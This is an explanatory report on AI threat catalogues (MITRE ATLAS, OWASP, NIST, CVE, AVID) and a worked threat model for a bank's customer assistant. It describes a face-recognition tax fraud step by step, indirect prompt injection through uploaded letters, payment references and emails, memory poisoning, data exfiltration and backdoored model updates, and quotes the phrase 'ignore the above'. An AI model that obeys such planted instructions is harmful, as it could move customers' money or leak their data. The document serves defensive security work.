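Some of the best evidence about real attacks comes from victims who don't want to publish it. A bank that admits someone fooled its AI assistant may lose customers and attract copycat attacks. MITRE (2023) was working on protected or anonymised reporting for such cases, drawing on its experience with other kinds of threat report.

The resulting scheme, AI Incident Sharing, opened in October 2024. Anyone can report an incident through a website separate from the main catalogue, and MITRE considers organisations that do so for membership of the group that receives its anonymised data. Members learn about attacks that never become public case studies, and MITRE learns about real incidents that it could not find through published research alone.

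Anonymity is harder to guarantee for unusual systems. If only three banks use a particular kind of assistant, removing the bank's name from a report may not conceal its identity. The public also can't tell from ATLAS how many reports MITRE receives or how serious they are. Reporting to MITRE doesn't replace legally required reports, so a European bank would still have to tell its supervisor about a major incident under DORA.

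### A tax fraud in eight steps

The case study AML.CS0004 describes a real crime in which two people in China set up a shell company and issued fake invoices through a local government tax system. The system used face recognition to check who was logging in. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, dates the start of the scheme to 2018 and names the Shanghai tax authority as the operator. PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* lists the steps as ATLAS records them.

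| Step | Tactic | What the fraudsters did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reconnaissance | Bought identity details and high-definition face photos on an online black market |
| 2 | Resource Development | Registered accounts in the tax system in the victims' names |
| 3 | Resource Development | Bought customised cheap mobile phones |
| 4 | Resource Development | Obtained modified Android software and a virtual camera app |
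| 5 | Resource Development | Obtained software that turns a still photo into a video with movements such as blinking |
| 6 | AI Model Access | Used the virtual camera app to show the video to the face-recognition service |
| 7 | Initial Access | Passed the check and entered the tax system as the victim |
| 8 | Impact | Sent invoices to supposed clients |

A virtual camera app feeds a prepared video to another app in place of the phone's live camera picture, so the tax system received what looked like a person in front of a phone. Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* reports that the faces in the videos nodded, blinked and opened their mouths, presumably to pass a check that a live person was present.

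The model is directly involved only in steps 6 and 7. The earlier steps are purchases and preparation, and most of them would look familiar to an investigator of ordinary identity fraud. The case also shows why evasion is a broad category. The face in the video was the victim's, so a model better at matching faces might have accepted it too. The mistake was assuming that the picture came from a live camera. Checking whether the phone was running modified software might have stopped the fraud without changing the face-matching model.

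The size of the fraud is less certain than ATLAS's publicity suggests. MITRE (2023) says the attack caused losses of more than $77 million, and AVID says the pair fraudulently collected that amount. But the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* gives $76.2 million as the value of the fake invoices. Buyers normally pay a small part of the face value of fake invoices and use the invoices to reduce their tax bills, so the fraudsters' earnings and the lost tax were probably both well below $77 million.

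The eight steps also leave out facts that a defender would want, such as how many accounts the pair opened, how often the check rejected them and how the authorities found out. Biometric Update traces the story to a report in a Chinese newspaper, the Xinhua Daily Telegraph. The case is good evidence that criminals have beaten a face-recognition system in a government service, but weak evidence of how hard it was.

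### What ATLAS does not do

ATLAS covers only attacks that someone has carried out or shown to work. MITRE (2023) aims to give analysts and developers a picture of realistic threats, and requiring evidence keeps out speculation. The "feasible" rating relaxes this requirement by admitting academic results, so defenders can learn about some attacks before criminals use them. ATLAS still omits attacks that nobody has reported, whether because they are new or because the victims kept quiet, so the absence of a technique is not evidence that a system is safe from it.

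ATLAS also does not rank attacks by the risk they pose. MITRE has added a filter that sorts techniques by maturity, and Cunningham and Dotter recommend using it to decide which threats to deal with first. In its OpenClaw report, MITRE treats maturity as a stand-in for how likely an attack is. This is a rough measure, because a single incident is enough to make a technique "realized", however rarely attackers use it. PromptRiskDB shows the highest maturity rating for AML.T0008.001, Consumer Hardware, which in the tax fraud meant buying cheap phones. No bank can prevent that, and the record lists no mitigation. The website also gives the technique a priority score of 40, which does not come from MITRE.

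A universal ranking would be hard to defend anyway, because the damage a technique can do depends on what the system controls, and MITRE cannot know this for every organisation that reads ATLAS. Evading a model that recommends films does little harm, while evading a bank's identity check can let an attacker empty an account. The drawback of leaving the ranking to users is that a small company with no security specialists gets more than a hundred techniques and little help in choosing among them.

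ATLAS also sets no required level of protection. MITRE (2023) describes mitigations as security concepts and classes of technology that can prevent an attack from succeeding. One mitigation for prompt injection, for example, is Generative AI Guardrails. The name could refer to a carefully tested filter or a weak one, and it does not indicate how many attacks the filter should stop. A company could install one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues got past and still say that it had applied a mitigation from ATLAS.

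In 2023, MITRE listed the uses of ATLAS as informing analysts and developers, supporting threat assessments and red teaming, understanding how attackers behave, and reporting attacks. It has never presented the catalogue as a test that a company can pass. Anyone who wants to use ATLAS as a requirement, for instance in a contract, has to specify the level of protection and name a particular release. Without a named release, the list of attacks could change every month.

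## The other public catalogues of AI threats and how they fit together

MITRE organises ATLAS by what attackers do, while OWASP ranks risks in short lists and, in its AI Exchange, pairs threats with controls. NIST sorts attacks into classes. The CVE programme numbers individual software flaws, and the AI Incident Database collects events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. A fraudster's letter to the bank's customer assistant could appear in all of these catalogues, under a different heading in each.

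### OWASP's ranked lists

OWASP has ranked the main risks to web applications since 2003 and published its first list for language model applications in 2023. Project lead Steve Wilson said in OWASP's announcement that contributors brainstormed, voted and gathered feedback from professionals for the 2025 edition. OWASP (2026) released the current edition on 3 August. Each of the ten entries explains a risk, gives attack scenarios and recommends countermeasures.

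The 2026 ranking now uses incident data as well as opinion. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells security testing, reports that OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and could classify 6,639 of them. The vote counts for three quarters of the result and the incidents for one quarter.

| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
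| 1 | 1 | Prompt Injection | Text or other input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | The application reveals personal, financial or secret data |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive Agency | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than its task needs |
| 4 | 3 | Supply Chain | A bought or downloaded component is unsafe |
| 5 | 4 | Data and Model Poisoning | Someone corrupts the training data or the model |
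| 6 | 10 | Unbounded Consumption | Unlimited queries run up costs, block the service or let someone copy the model |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | A wrong but convincing answer leads to a wrong decision or action |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden Context Exposure (formerly System Prompt Leakage) | Outsiders extract the operator's instructions or tool descriptions |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | The index from which the model retrieves documents has flaws |
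| 10 | 5 | Improper Output Handling | Other software trusts the model's output without checking it |

OWASP ranks the risks relative to one another. Improper Output Handling fell five places even though OWASP widened the entry, and Invicti attributes the drop to the other risks having become more urgent.

Prompt injection came first in the vote, but the incident data alone would have put it outside the top ten. Weighting the vote at 0.75 and the data at 0.25 does not obviously explain why it stayed first. If OWASP averaged ranks, prompt injection would have scored at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive Information Disclosure, on which Invicti says the vote and the data fully agree, would have beaten it with a score of 2 if it was second in both. If OWASP combined scores instead, prompt injection's lead in the vote must have been more than a third of its deficit in the incident data.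 Either the vote strongly favoured prompt injection or the editors also used their judgement.

OWASP, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, says the count is low because security teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, but the same argument could be used to defend almost any widely feared risk, whatever the data showed. Testing it would require a count of failed attacks, which companies rarely publish.

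Misinformation had the opposite result, ranking near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident data. It can also occur without an attacker, so the OWASP list covers more than attacks. The bank's assistant, for example, could misstate a repayment date even if no one had tampered with it.

In December 2025 OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Its entries include hijacking an agent's goal, misusing its tools and poisoning its memory. John Sotiropoulos, who co-led the work, said in OWASP's announcement that the guidance was based on real attacks. According to Invicti, the language model list is for models that are one component of an application, while the agentic list is for models that take actions, using tools and memory that persists between sessions.

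The bank would need both lists for its assistant, which answers questions and can also change accounts. Neither list is meant for the loan scorer, because it contains no language model. OWASP has another list, first drafted in 2023, for machine learning models in general.

### The AI Exchange

OWASP's *AI Exchange* is a separate project and much longer, at 383 pages. It groups threats by where the attacker gets in, and gives countermeasures for each group. Input threats include the applicant's rearranged debts and the instruction hidden in a letter. Development-time threats include the broker's fake repayment records. A third group covers conventional attacks on a running system, such as stealing the scorer's parameters from a server. The guide also has chapters on testing, privacy, and the general controls that every organisation should have.

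Unlike the two Top 10 lists, the AI Exchange covers both of the bank's systems. OWASP's *AI Exchange Charter* limits the Exchange to threats against AI systems and the resulting harm. Its stated aim is "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards", and anyone may reuse the text without giving credit.

The AI Exchange does not rank the threats, so readers have to work out which ones matter for their system. The charter's roadmap includes helping readers recognise their kind of deployment and find the relevant parts. For a small company with one chatbot, a list of ten risks is an easier place to start.

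### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

NIST's taxonomy began as *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), a draft by one NIST employee and four MITRE employees. Later editions were based on literature reviews and conversations with specialists. Each entry covers a class of attack and defines it by the kind of system, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

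The 2025 edition numbers each class. Vassilev and colleagues arrange the classes under the goals of availability, integrity and privacy, and add headings for misuse and attacks on the supply chain. Misuse means getting round the restrictions on what a generative model will produce. The same attack can appear under several headings. For example, indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015), in which a third party plants the instructions, comes under availability, integrity and privacy.

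The entry explains how hidden instructions can serve all three goals. They can reduce a service's availability by making the model carry out a long task before every answer or by forbidding it to use its search tool. They can damage integrity by making the model summarise a document wrongly, and privacy by making it collect information about the user and pass it on. An instruction in an email could also tell a mail assistant to send the same text to all the user's contacts, and so spread like a computer worm.

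The taxonomy also describes the weaknesses of common defences, which few short lists have room for. But Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the application. They also exclude ordinary inaccuracy and other failures that involve no attacker.

The 2025 edition covered agent security in less than a page. The draft successor, SP 2400-102 of 9 November 2026, focuses on it. According to NIST, the draft keeps the earlier classification of attacks and has a separate index for agents that lets readers refer to each attack precisely. A bank could then cite the same entry in a test report and in a supplier contract. NIST is taking comments until 18 December and may still change the entries, so it would be wise to wait for the final version.

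### Records of flaws and harms

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list that has numbered individual software flaws since 1999. A record typically names a product, the affected versions and the kind of damage an attacker could do. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists the types of mistake behind such flaws. MITRE runs both with money from the US government. Most security software uses their numbers, so a company can scan its computers for known flaws and check that it has installed the fixes.

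This works for much of the software in an AI system. A buffer overflow in a machine learning library is a mistake in particular lines of code, and it gets a CVE number like any other software flaw.

A flaw in a model's behaviour is harder to number. It has no location in the code, and the same attack may work on one attempt and fail on the next. A supplier can change a hosted model without giving it a new version number, so a list of affected versions may mean little to a customer. Many models are vulnerable to prompt injection, and it is unclear whether it should have one number, one for each model, or one for each product built on a model. The damage depends on what each company lets the model do, so one record cannot state it for every customer. Many of these flaws also have no patch, so there is no clear point at which to close a record.

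Some prompt injection flaws have CVE numbers. In June 2025, Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 for a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot later leak company data, even if the employee who received it clicked on nothing. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. The record covers one route to the data in one product, and the fix did not stop language models from reading instructions in emails.

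CWE has had a general entry for prompt injection since 2024, CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". The wording follows the entry for SQL injection and suggests that a careful developer could make the input harmless. David C's comparison of the two attacks implies that this is often impossible.

There is still a good case for numbering such flaws where possible. A public record puts pressure on the supplier to respond and stops two teams from reporting the same flaw as separate discoveries. A flaw without a number can also be left out of the scanners and patching deadlines that security teams rely on.

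Other databases record failures that CVE was not designed for. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit organisation, collects events in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. Its evidence is mostly news reports, which anyone can submit and editors review. It includes attacks, such as the corruption of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, and accidents, such as the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018. The reports usually describe who was harmed better than they explain the technical cause. The database also misses harm that never reaches the press, so it would probably not include a bank that quietly lost money through a poisoned loan-scoring model.

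AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, is closer to a CVE for models. It accepts evidence, such as test results, that a model fails in a certain way, and it covers ethical and performance problems as well as security ones. It can therefore include a model's biased answers, which would rarely qualify as a software vulnerability. The drawback is that its entries mix attacks with defects that cause problems without an attacker.

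NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a May workshop with more than 400 participants, is similarly broad. It covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The tasks it leaves for future work include sharing information about incidents.

Prompt injection's low count in OWASP's data may be partly due to these gaps, and not only to strong defences. An attack on one bank's private assistant may leave no public record, and an editor may classify a successful attack by its result, as a data leak, rather than as prompt injection.

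### Prompt injection in nine catalogues

| Catalogue | Name of the entry | What it tells a defender | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051), direct or indirect | Where the injection comes in a sequence of steps, with cases | How likely it is against a given system |
| OWASP language model list | Prompt Injection (LLM01:2026) | It is the top risk, and instructions can also hide in images or persist in memory | How far it is ahead of the other risks |
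| OWASP agentic list | Mainly Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) | What can happen once an attacker redirects an agent | Systems that only produce text |
| AI Exchange | Direct and indirect prompt injection | Which controls to use, such as limiting the model's privileges | A rank among other threats |
| NIST taxonomy | Prompt Injection (NISTAML.018) and Indirect Prompt Injection (NISTAML.015) | What attackers want, which methods work and where defences fail | How much risk is acceptable |
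| CWE | CWE-1427 | The mistake of mixing untrusted text with instructions | Which products have the weakness |
| CVE | No general entry, only numbers for particular flaws | Which product is affected and how badly | The weakness that language models share |
| AI Incident Database | No general entry, only events | Who suffered harm, according to press reports | Often the technical cause |
| AVID | Records of particular failures | Evidence that a particular system failed | Attacks that nobody has submitted |

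The catalogues also define prompt injection differently. OWASP's definition, as Infosecurity Magazine reports it, includes input from a legitimate user that changes the model's behaviour in a way the developer did not intend. Under this definition, a customer could cause a prompt injection by innocently uploading a letter that contains the words "ignore the above". NIST's taxonomy deals only with attackers. It also counts jailbreaks as direct prompt injection, although the person who jailbreaks a chatbot is often its user and may not be trying to get anything from anyone else's account. Two surveys that report "prompt injection incidents" may therefore have counted different things.

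### Overlap and the MOSAIC group

Two industry groups also publish guidance. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies founded the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) in 2024 under the standards body OASIS Open. Its working groups write about securing the AI supply chain, preparing defenders, governing risk and designing agents safely. The Cloud Security Alliance, whose members include cloud providers and their customers, published an AI Controls Matrix in 2025 with 243 control objectives in 18 areas. The matrix lists what an organisation should have in place, so it is closer to an auditor's checklist than a catalogue of attacks.

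Some of the overlap between these documents is useful, because a developer who wants ten priorities and an analyst reconstructing an attack need different texts. Overlap becomes a problem when a company has to satisfy several customers who prefer different catalogues, or when one event is mistaken for several. The Chinese tax fraud, for instance, is in ATLAS, AVID and PromptRiskDB, so someone adding up records could count it three times.

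Publishers provide mappings, which are tables that link an entry in one catalogue to related entries in others. The 2026 OWASP list has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks. By Invicti's account, three of the nine come from MITRE, two from NIST, one from the Cloud Security Alliance and three from OWASP. NIST's taxonomy of attacks is not among them. The appendix lists the version of each framework, which keeps the references accurate, but MITRE updates ATLAS every month, so new techniques will be missing until OWASP revises the table.

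A mapping can link entries of different kinds. Excessive Agency, for example, is a design fault that makes many attacks worse, while an ATLAS technique is something an attacker does. So a company that has dealt with one linked technique may not have dealt with Excessive Agency itself.

On 21 April 2026, several of the publishers formed MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination) at a forum in Arlington, Virginia. According to SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026), the founding participants were OWASP, SANS, NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance, the Center for Internet Security, CoSAI and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. They plan to share their work schedules, agree on definitions of basic terms such as "safety", "security" and "risk", and decide how the group will run, but they don't intend to write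 another framework.

The AI Exchange also contributed a shared taxonomy on OpenCRE, an open-source platform that links terms and controls across standards. A test version was available in April. OWASP's projects therefore have three sets of mappings to maintain: this taxonomy, the appendix, and a separate "crosswalk" that OWASP (2026) announced in September.

SANS, which trains security staff, argues that conflicting guidance slows defenders down, and its head of research says students get different answers about which framework to follow. SANS also cites its own survey, in which 60% of organisations said their teams lacked the skills to handle current threats and 27% reported breaches linked to skills gaps. Those figures are about skills, so they are weak evidence that fragmented guidance causes breaches. Common definitions would still make it easier to compare incident counts.

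MITRE, which runs ATLAS, CVE and CWE, is not listed as a founding participant in MOSAIC. The AI Exchange names MITRE as a partner, so the two may coordinate directly. But common terms will be of limited use to a security team unless the catalogues it uses most adopt them. MOSAIC is voluntary, so no publisher has to withdraw or merge a document.

### Who the "community" is

OWASP says that hundreds of experts contributed to the 2026 list and that the project has more than 30,000 members. The membership figure counts people who joined on LinkedIn, which takes one click, so it indicates interest more than work. Volunteers usually gain experience, contacts and a line on their CV. Many also work for companies that sell security.

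Wilson, who founded the language model list, is chief AI and product officer at the security company Exabeam. The security companies F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo became sponsors in 2026, and the project publishes a directory of AI security products. These companies benefit if buyers worry about the risks their products address. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells protection for agents, said in the same announcement that Excessive Agency's rise to third place "tells enterprises where to start".

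Bargury and Invicti both report that the incident data supported that ranking, so it is not necessarily biased. OWASP's main advice on prompt injection is also to limit what a model can do after a successful attack, which a company can often do without buying anything. Vendors see attacks on many customers, so a list written without them would probably be worse. The incident data partly limit vendors' influence, but they carry only a quarter of the weight and cannot easily change the result of the vote.

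Companies also help write NIST's taxonomy, although NIST itself does not sell security products. Two Cisco employees co-wrote the 2025 edition, and Cisco publicised its part on its blog. The 2026 draft (Vassilev and colleagues) lists authors from NIST, Northeastern University, the UK's AI Security Institute and ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voices. The public can comment on each draft before the text is final.

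State-funded catalogues depend on the government that funds them. The president's order on "Super Intelligence" changed the wording of NIST's draft. In April 2025, MITRE's contract to run CVE came within a day of expiring before the government extended it. Security teams around the world use CVE numbers, but most have no say in whether the US government keeps funding the program.

Organisations that use AI systems have the most direct interest in guidance that is short, accurate and cheap to follow. Five banks helped MITRE with its recent additions to ATLAS, but all five outside supporters quoted in OWASP's September announcement were security vendors. OWASP's hundreds of contributors may well include banks and hospitals, but a small firm that has just bought its first chatbot is unlikely to have staff to spare for the work.

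## How defenders turn the catalogues into protection, detection and response

An ATLAS entry describes an attack and names a few kinds of countermeasure. The bank's security staff still have to decide which measures to build into the customer assistant, what to record, and what to do when an attack succeeds. Staff who do this work are known as the blue team, while a red team attacks the system to test it. Government agencies have written guidance for blue teams at several levels of detail, but it is all voluntary for a private bank, and NIST has not finished the most detailed part.

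### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework lists results that an organisation's security work should achieve, such as finding harmful events on its networks, and lets the organisation choose how to achieve them. The results fall into six groups: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a draft by staff of NIST and MITRE, goes through the same results and describes what changes when AI is involved.

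It does this separately for three areas. "Secure" covers protecting an organisation's own AI systems, "Defend" covers using AI in security work, for instance to sort alerts, and "Thwart" covers attackers who use AI, for instance to write convincing fake emails. Only Secure deals directly with attacks on the customer assistant, but the areas overlap. If the bank used a language model to sort its security alerts, that model would read text written by attackers, and the bank would have to protect it much as it protects the assistant.

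Megas and colleagues recommend logging an AI system's network traffic separately, so that investigators can tell whether a person or the system initiated an action. For the bank, such a log would help show whether the customer or the assistant changed the customer's phone number. The draft gives top priority to tracking what AI systems do on a computer, because they can write and run their own code. It also cites ATLAS mitigations by number, along with OWASP's lists and NIST's taxonomy, so readers can look up the catalogue material relevant to each aim.

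Many other entries contain only the sentence "Standard cybersecurity practices apply." This could mean that AI makes no difference, or that nobody has yet worked out what the difference is. According to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), a public session in April covered two topics: the meaning of that phrase and the priority from 1 to 3 that the draft gives each result in each area. NIST offered four options for the priorities: keep the three levels with better definitions, add a fourth, rank each result by how far AI security differs from ordinary security, or drop the priorities. Ranking by difference would probably help the bank most, because it already has an ordinary security programme and needs to know where it falls short.

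Comments on the draft closed on 30 January 2026. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues report in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (2026) that participants at a workshop that month discussed how to keep the Profile stable and the need for consistent terms. In November the project's renamed web page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST plans a fuller public draft before the final version.

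### The control overlays

NIST also publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls written mainly for US federal agencies. An overlay adapts a selection of these controls to one kind of system. In 2025 NIST began a project to write overlays for AI, called COSAiS (Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems). On 20 October 2026 it renamed the project COSIS (Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems) to comply with the president's order on wording.

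NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five use cases:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents together
- developing AI systems

NIST says organisations can use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as suit them, although a customer or supervisor may later require more.

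NIST (2026) explained the method in an outline of the overlay for predictive AI. NIST matches the attacks in its taxonomy to controls in SP 800-53, notes which controls an organisation should already have, and adapts the selection to the use case. For example, SP 800-53 requires vulnerability scans but lets the organisation decide how often to run them. The outline suggests scanning when a model goes into use, after any significant change to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals that depend on the risk.

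The method assumes, among other things, that the organisation already has a working security programme and that a failure of the AI system would do moderate rather than severe harm. NIST plans to revisit the second assumption, which may be too optimistic for an assistant that can move customers' money.

This overlay fits the bank's loan scorer well. One of its two worked cases is a model that screens job applications from the public, and applicants could try to fool it much as loan applicants could try to fool the scorer. The overlay fits the assistant less well, because the outline recommends checking incoming data for system commands, as software does to detect SQL injection. That check works on a form full of numbers but not on a letter given to a language model.

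For the assistant, the bank would need the overlay on generative AI and probably the one on single agents. Its supplier would need the developer overlay, which NIST wants to link to its existing advice on securing the files and data that make up a model. None of these exists as a draft. NIST planned to publish drafts of the general introduction and the predictive overlay by the end of June 2026, but in October the project page still had only the 2025 concept paper and the outline. NIST aims to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. The outline cites attacks by their numbers in the 2025 taxonomy, so NIST may have to revise the references when the new edition is final.

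### The joint guidance of the security agencies

The American agencies CISA and the NSA, working with allied agencies, have published three shorter guides that are already final. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, from April 2024, is for organisations that run models built by someone else. It covers checking that nobody has altered the model's files, protecting the interfaces through which other software reaches the model, and monitoring the model's behaviour.

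*AI Data Security*, from May 2025, recommends recording where data came from and using digital signatures to detect tampering. Signatures would reveal changes made to the bank's repayment records after staff entered them, but not a broker's fake records that arrived through the normal process, because the bank would have signed those too.

Six agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published the third guide, on agents, on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). The guide, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), warns that agents inherit the weaknesses of the language models inside them. In its example, a phishing email contains instructions that cause an agent monitoring the inbox to download malware.

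The agencies recommend introducing agents gradually and limiting them to low-risk tasks (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They also want strict limits on what agents may do, continuous monitoring and human oversight. Changing a customer's phone number is not a low-risk task, because a bank may use that number to confirm payments. A bank following this advice would first release an assistant that only answers questions, then let it read accounts, and let it request changes only after both stages had gone well.

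### What the bank has to protect

Suppose the bank has reached the last stage and wants a threat model, a structured account of what could go wrong with the assistant and what to do about it. The blue team starts by listing the assets, most obviously the customers' money and personal data. It lists contact details separately because a fraudster who changes them can receive the codes meant for the customer. It also lists the account tool's passwords and keys, the assistant's instructions, anything the assistant remembers between chats, and the logs, which will contain copies of payslips and letters. The model's parameters belong to the supplier, but the bank depends on them.

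The team then draws the trust boundaries, the points where information passes between parties or components that the bank trusts to different degrees. The assistant has five:

1. The customer types into the chat window. The bank knows who has logged in, but not whether that person is honest.
2. A customer uploads a document that a stranger may have written.
3. The model asks the account tool to do something.
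4. The account tool returns data to the model, including text that other people wrote.
5. Text goes to the supplier's servers, and answers and new model versions come back.

The fourth boundary is easy to overlook because the data comes from the bank's own computers. But anyone who sends a customer one cent can write a payment reference, and the assistant may read it when the customer asks about recent transactions, even if the customer uploads nothing.

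The model has no internal boundary, so the team has to assume that the letter's author may control whatever the model does next. That makes the third boundary the most important, since the account tool is ordinary software that can reject a request.

### Choosing the techniques

For each boundary, the team looks for ATLAS techniques that an attacker could use there. It can rule out many quickly. Escape to Host means breaking out of a restricted environment into the computer that runs it, which is unrealistic if the assistant can't run code. Discover AI Model Family hardly matters if the bank says publicly whose model it uses. Attacks on the training data happen at the supplier, so the bank addresses them through tests and the contract.

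The team should write down its reasons for leaving a technique out, because a later change may make it relevant. For example, if the bank later lets the assistant run small programs to analyse spending, Escape to Host belongs in the threat model. The team should also record which ATLAS release it used.

A team that starts from the OWASP lists can find the matching ATLAS entries in OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, which links 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks.

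### Choosing the controls

The team prefers controls that ordinary code enforces. The account tool should take the customer's identity from the login and ignore any account number the model supplies. A hijacked assistant then cannot open someone else's account.

Once the model has read outside text, the account tool should refuse every change for the rest of that chat. This software rule applies David C's advice to reduce the model's privileges. The drawback is that a customer who uploads a letter and then wants to report a new address has to start another chat. Payment references would also trigger the rule, so the tool should leave them out unless the customer asks for them.

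Payments and changes of contact details should also need the customer's confirmation outside the chat. The confirmation request has to go to the old phone number, or an attacker who changed the number would receive it. Ordinary code should write the request, because a customer might approve a payment to a fraudster if the model gave it a harmless description.

The assistant also needs its own account on the bank's systems, separate from those of staff and other software. NIST uses this measure as its example of a Profile entry because it lets an organisation trace actions to the AI system that took them. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised in July that a person should approve an agent's high-impact or sensitive actions. The customer could approve the assistant's small payments, and an employee could approve large ones.

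These measures do not stop the model from telling a customer something false. A hidden instruction could make the assistant give out a fraudster's phone number as the bank's fraud hotline. The bank can block phone numbers and web links that are not on its approved list, but no simple rule can catch every false statement about a loan.

### Deciding what to log and when to raise an alarm

Investigators need to reconstruct what the model read and what it tried to do. The log should therefore contain:

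- the customer's messages, any documents and the data that the account tool returned
- the versions of the model and of the bank's instructions
- the model's answer
- every request to the account tool, including those it refused
- the result of each confirmation

Such a log is also a target, and the bank needs to limit how long it keeps personal documents. But if it deletes them after a week, it may be unable to investigate a fraud that a customer notices a month later.

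Raising an alarm for every suspicious phrase would overwhelm staff. Suppose customers upload 10,000 documents a day, five of which contain hidden instructions. A filter that catches four of the five and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless documents would raise about 104 alarms a day, 100 of them false. Staff who find one real attack in every 26 alarms may soon stop checking the alarms carefully.

Refused requests are a better signal than the filter's results. An assistant processing an honest customer's payslip has little reason to request a new phone number, so such a request soon after a document arrives deserves immediate attention, even though the tool blocked it. The filter can still run in the background to help investigators find related documents.

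The table contains the main rows of the threat model. The last column shows decisions the team must make itself, because neither ATLAS nor the official guidance specifies them.

| ATLAS technique | Attack on the assistant | Main control | Alarm | First response | Left to the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Prompt Injection, Indirect | A hidden line in a letter changes what the assistant does | The tool refuses changes after the model reads outside text | A request for a change soon after a document arrives | End the chat and keep the document | How many attempts to expect |
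| AI Agent Tool Invocation | The hijacked assistant requests a payment or a new phone number | The customer confirms through the old number | Several customers reject a confirmation | Make the tool read-only | Whether to do this for every customer |
| AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | A one-cent payment carries an instruction in its reference | The tool leaves out references by default | The same odd reference reaches many accounts | Stop showing references to the model | Whether customers can do without references |
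| AI Agent Context Poisoning | An instruction stays in the assistant's memory and works in a later chat | The assistant stores no outside text between chats | A request that nothing in the current chat explains | Delete the affected memories | Whether the memory is worth the risk |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | The assistant sends account data to the fraudster | The assistant has no tool that contacts outside addresses | A blocked attempt to reach one | Close the route and find out what left | When to treat a suspected leak as real |
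| LLM Data Leakage | A user talks the assistant into revealing another customer's data | The tool returns only the logged-in customer's data | A request for another account | End the chat and check what the tool returned | How much data the model needs to see |
| AI Supply Chain Compromise | A new version of the model has a backdoor | The bank fixes the version and tests each new one | More refused requests after an update | Return to the previous version | How much testing is enough |

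### When an attack succeeds

Suppose a fraudster finds a route the team missed, and the assistant changes several customers' phone numbers. The response plan has to say who may act without asking for permission, because waiting for a manager's approval at night could cost customers money. It might have five steps:

1. The employee on duty makes the account tool read-only and blocks the document that carried the instruction.
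2. Investigators save the logs and search them for the same text and for similar requests.
3. Staff restore the old phone numbers, stop pending payments and call the affected customers.
4. Developers close the route.
5. The red team attacks the changed system before the bank restores the tool's powers.

In ordinary software, the fourth step would usually mean installing a patch, but here the developers have to change what surrounds the model. They can add a missing check to the account tool, require confirmation for another type of change, or permanently remove a function. Filtering out the fraudster's exact wording helps for a few hours at most.

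Returning to an earlier version of the model helps if an update caused the problem, but Megas and colleagues point out that it does not help if the older versions share the weakness. Building a resistant new model can be difficult. The bank can report the attack to its supplier, but it should not plan on receiving a better model within days.

In the fifth step, the testers should vary the wording of the original attack and try each version several times. Meanwhile, the bank must file the reports the law requires.

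### What the AI incident guides add

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61), by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, is NIST's general guide to handling security incidents. It ties incident response to all six groups of the Cybersecurity Framework, so preparation and recovery count as much as handling the emergency. Most of the bank's plan could come from this guide, because saving evidence, restoring records and calling customers are done the same way whether or not the attacker used a language model.

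In *AI Incident Management*, their slides for a May workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) asked whether AI incidents are really any different and whether existing guidance is enough. They proposed two categories of incident. In the first, someone attacks an AI system, for example by prompt injection, data poisoning or model theft. In the second, an AI system causes harm through misuse or malfunction, for example by inventing facts.

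They take their definition of the first category from a playbook by the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a CISA partnership with industry. The definition covers threats to the AI system, to other systems it enables, and to the information stored on any of them. The changed phone numbers would therefore count even though the model was undamaged.

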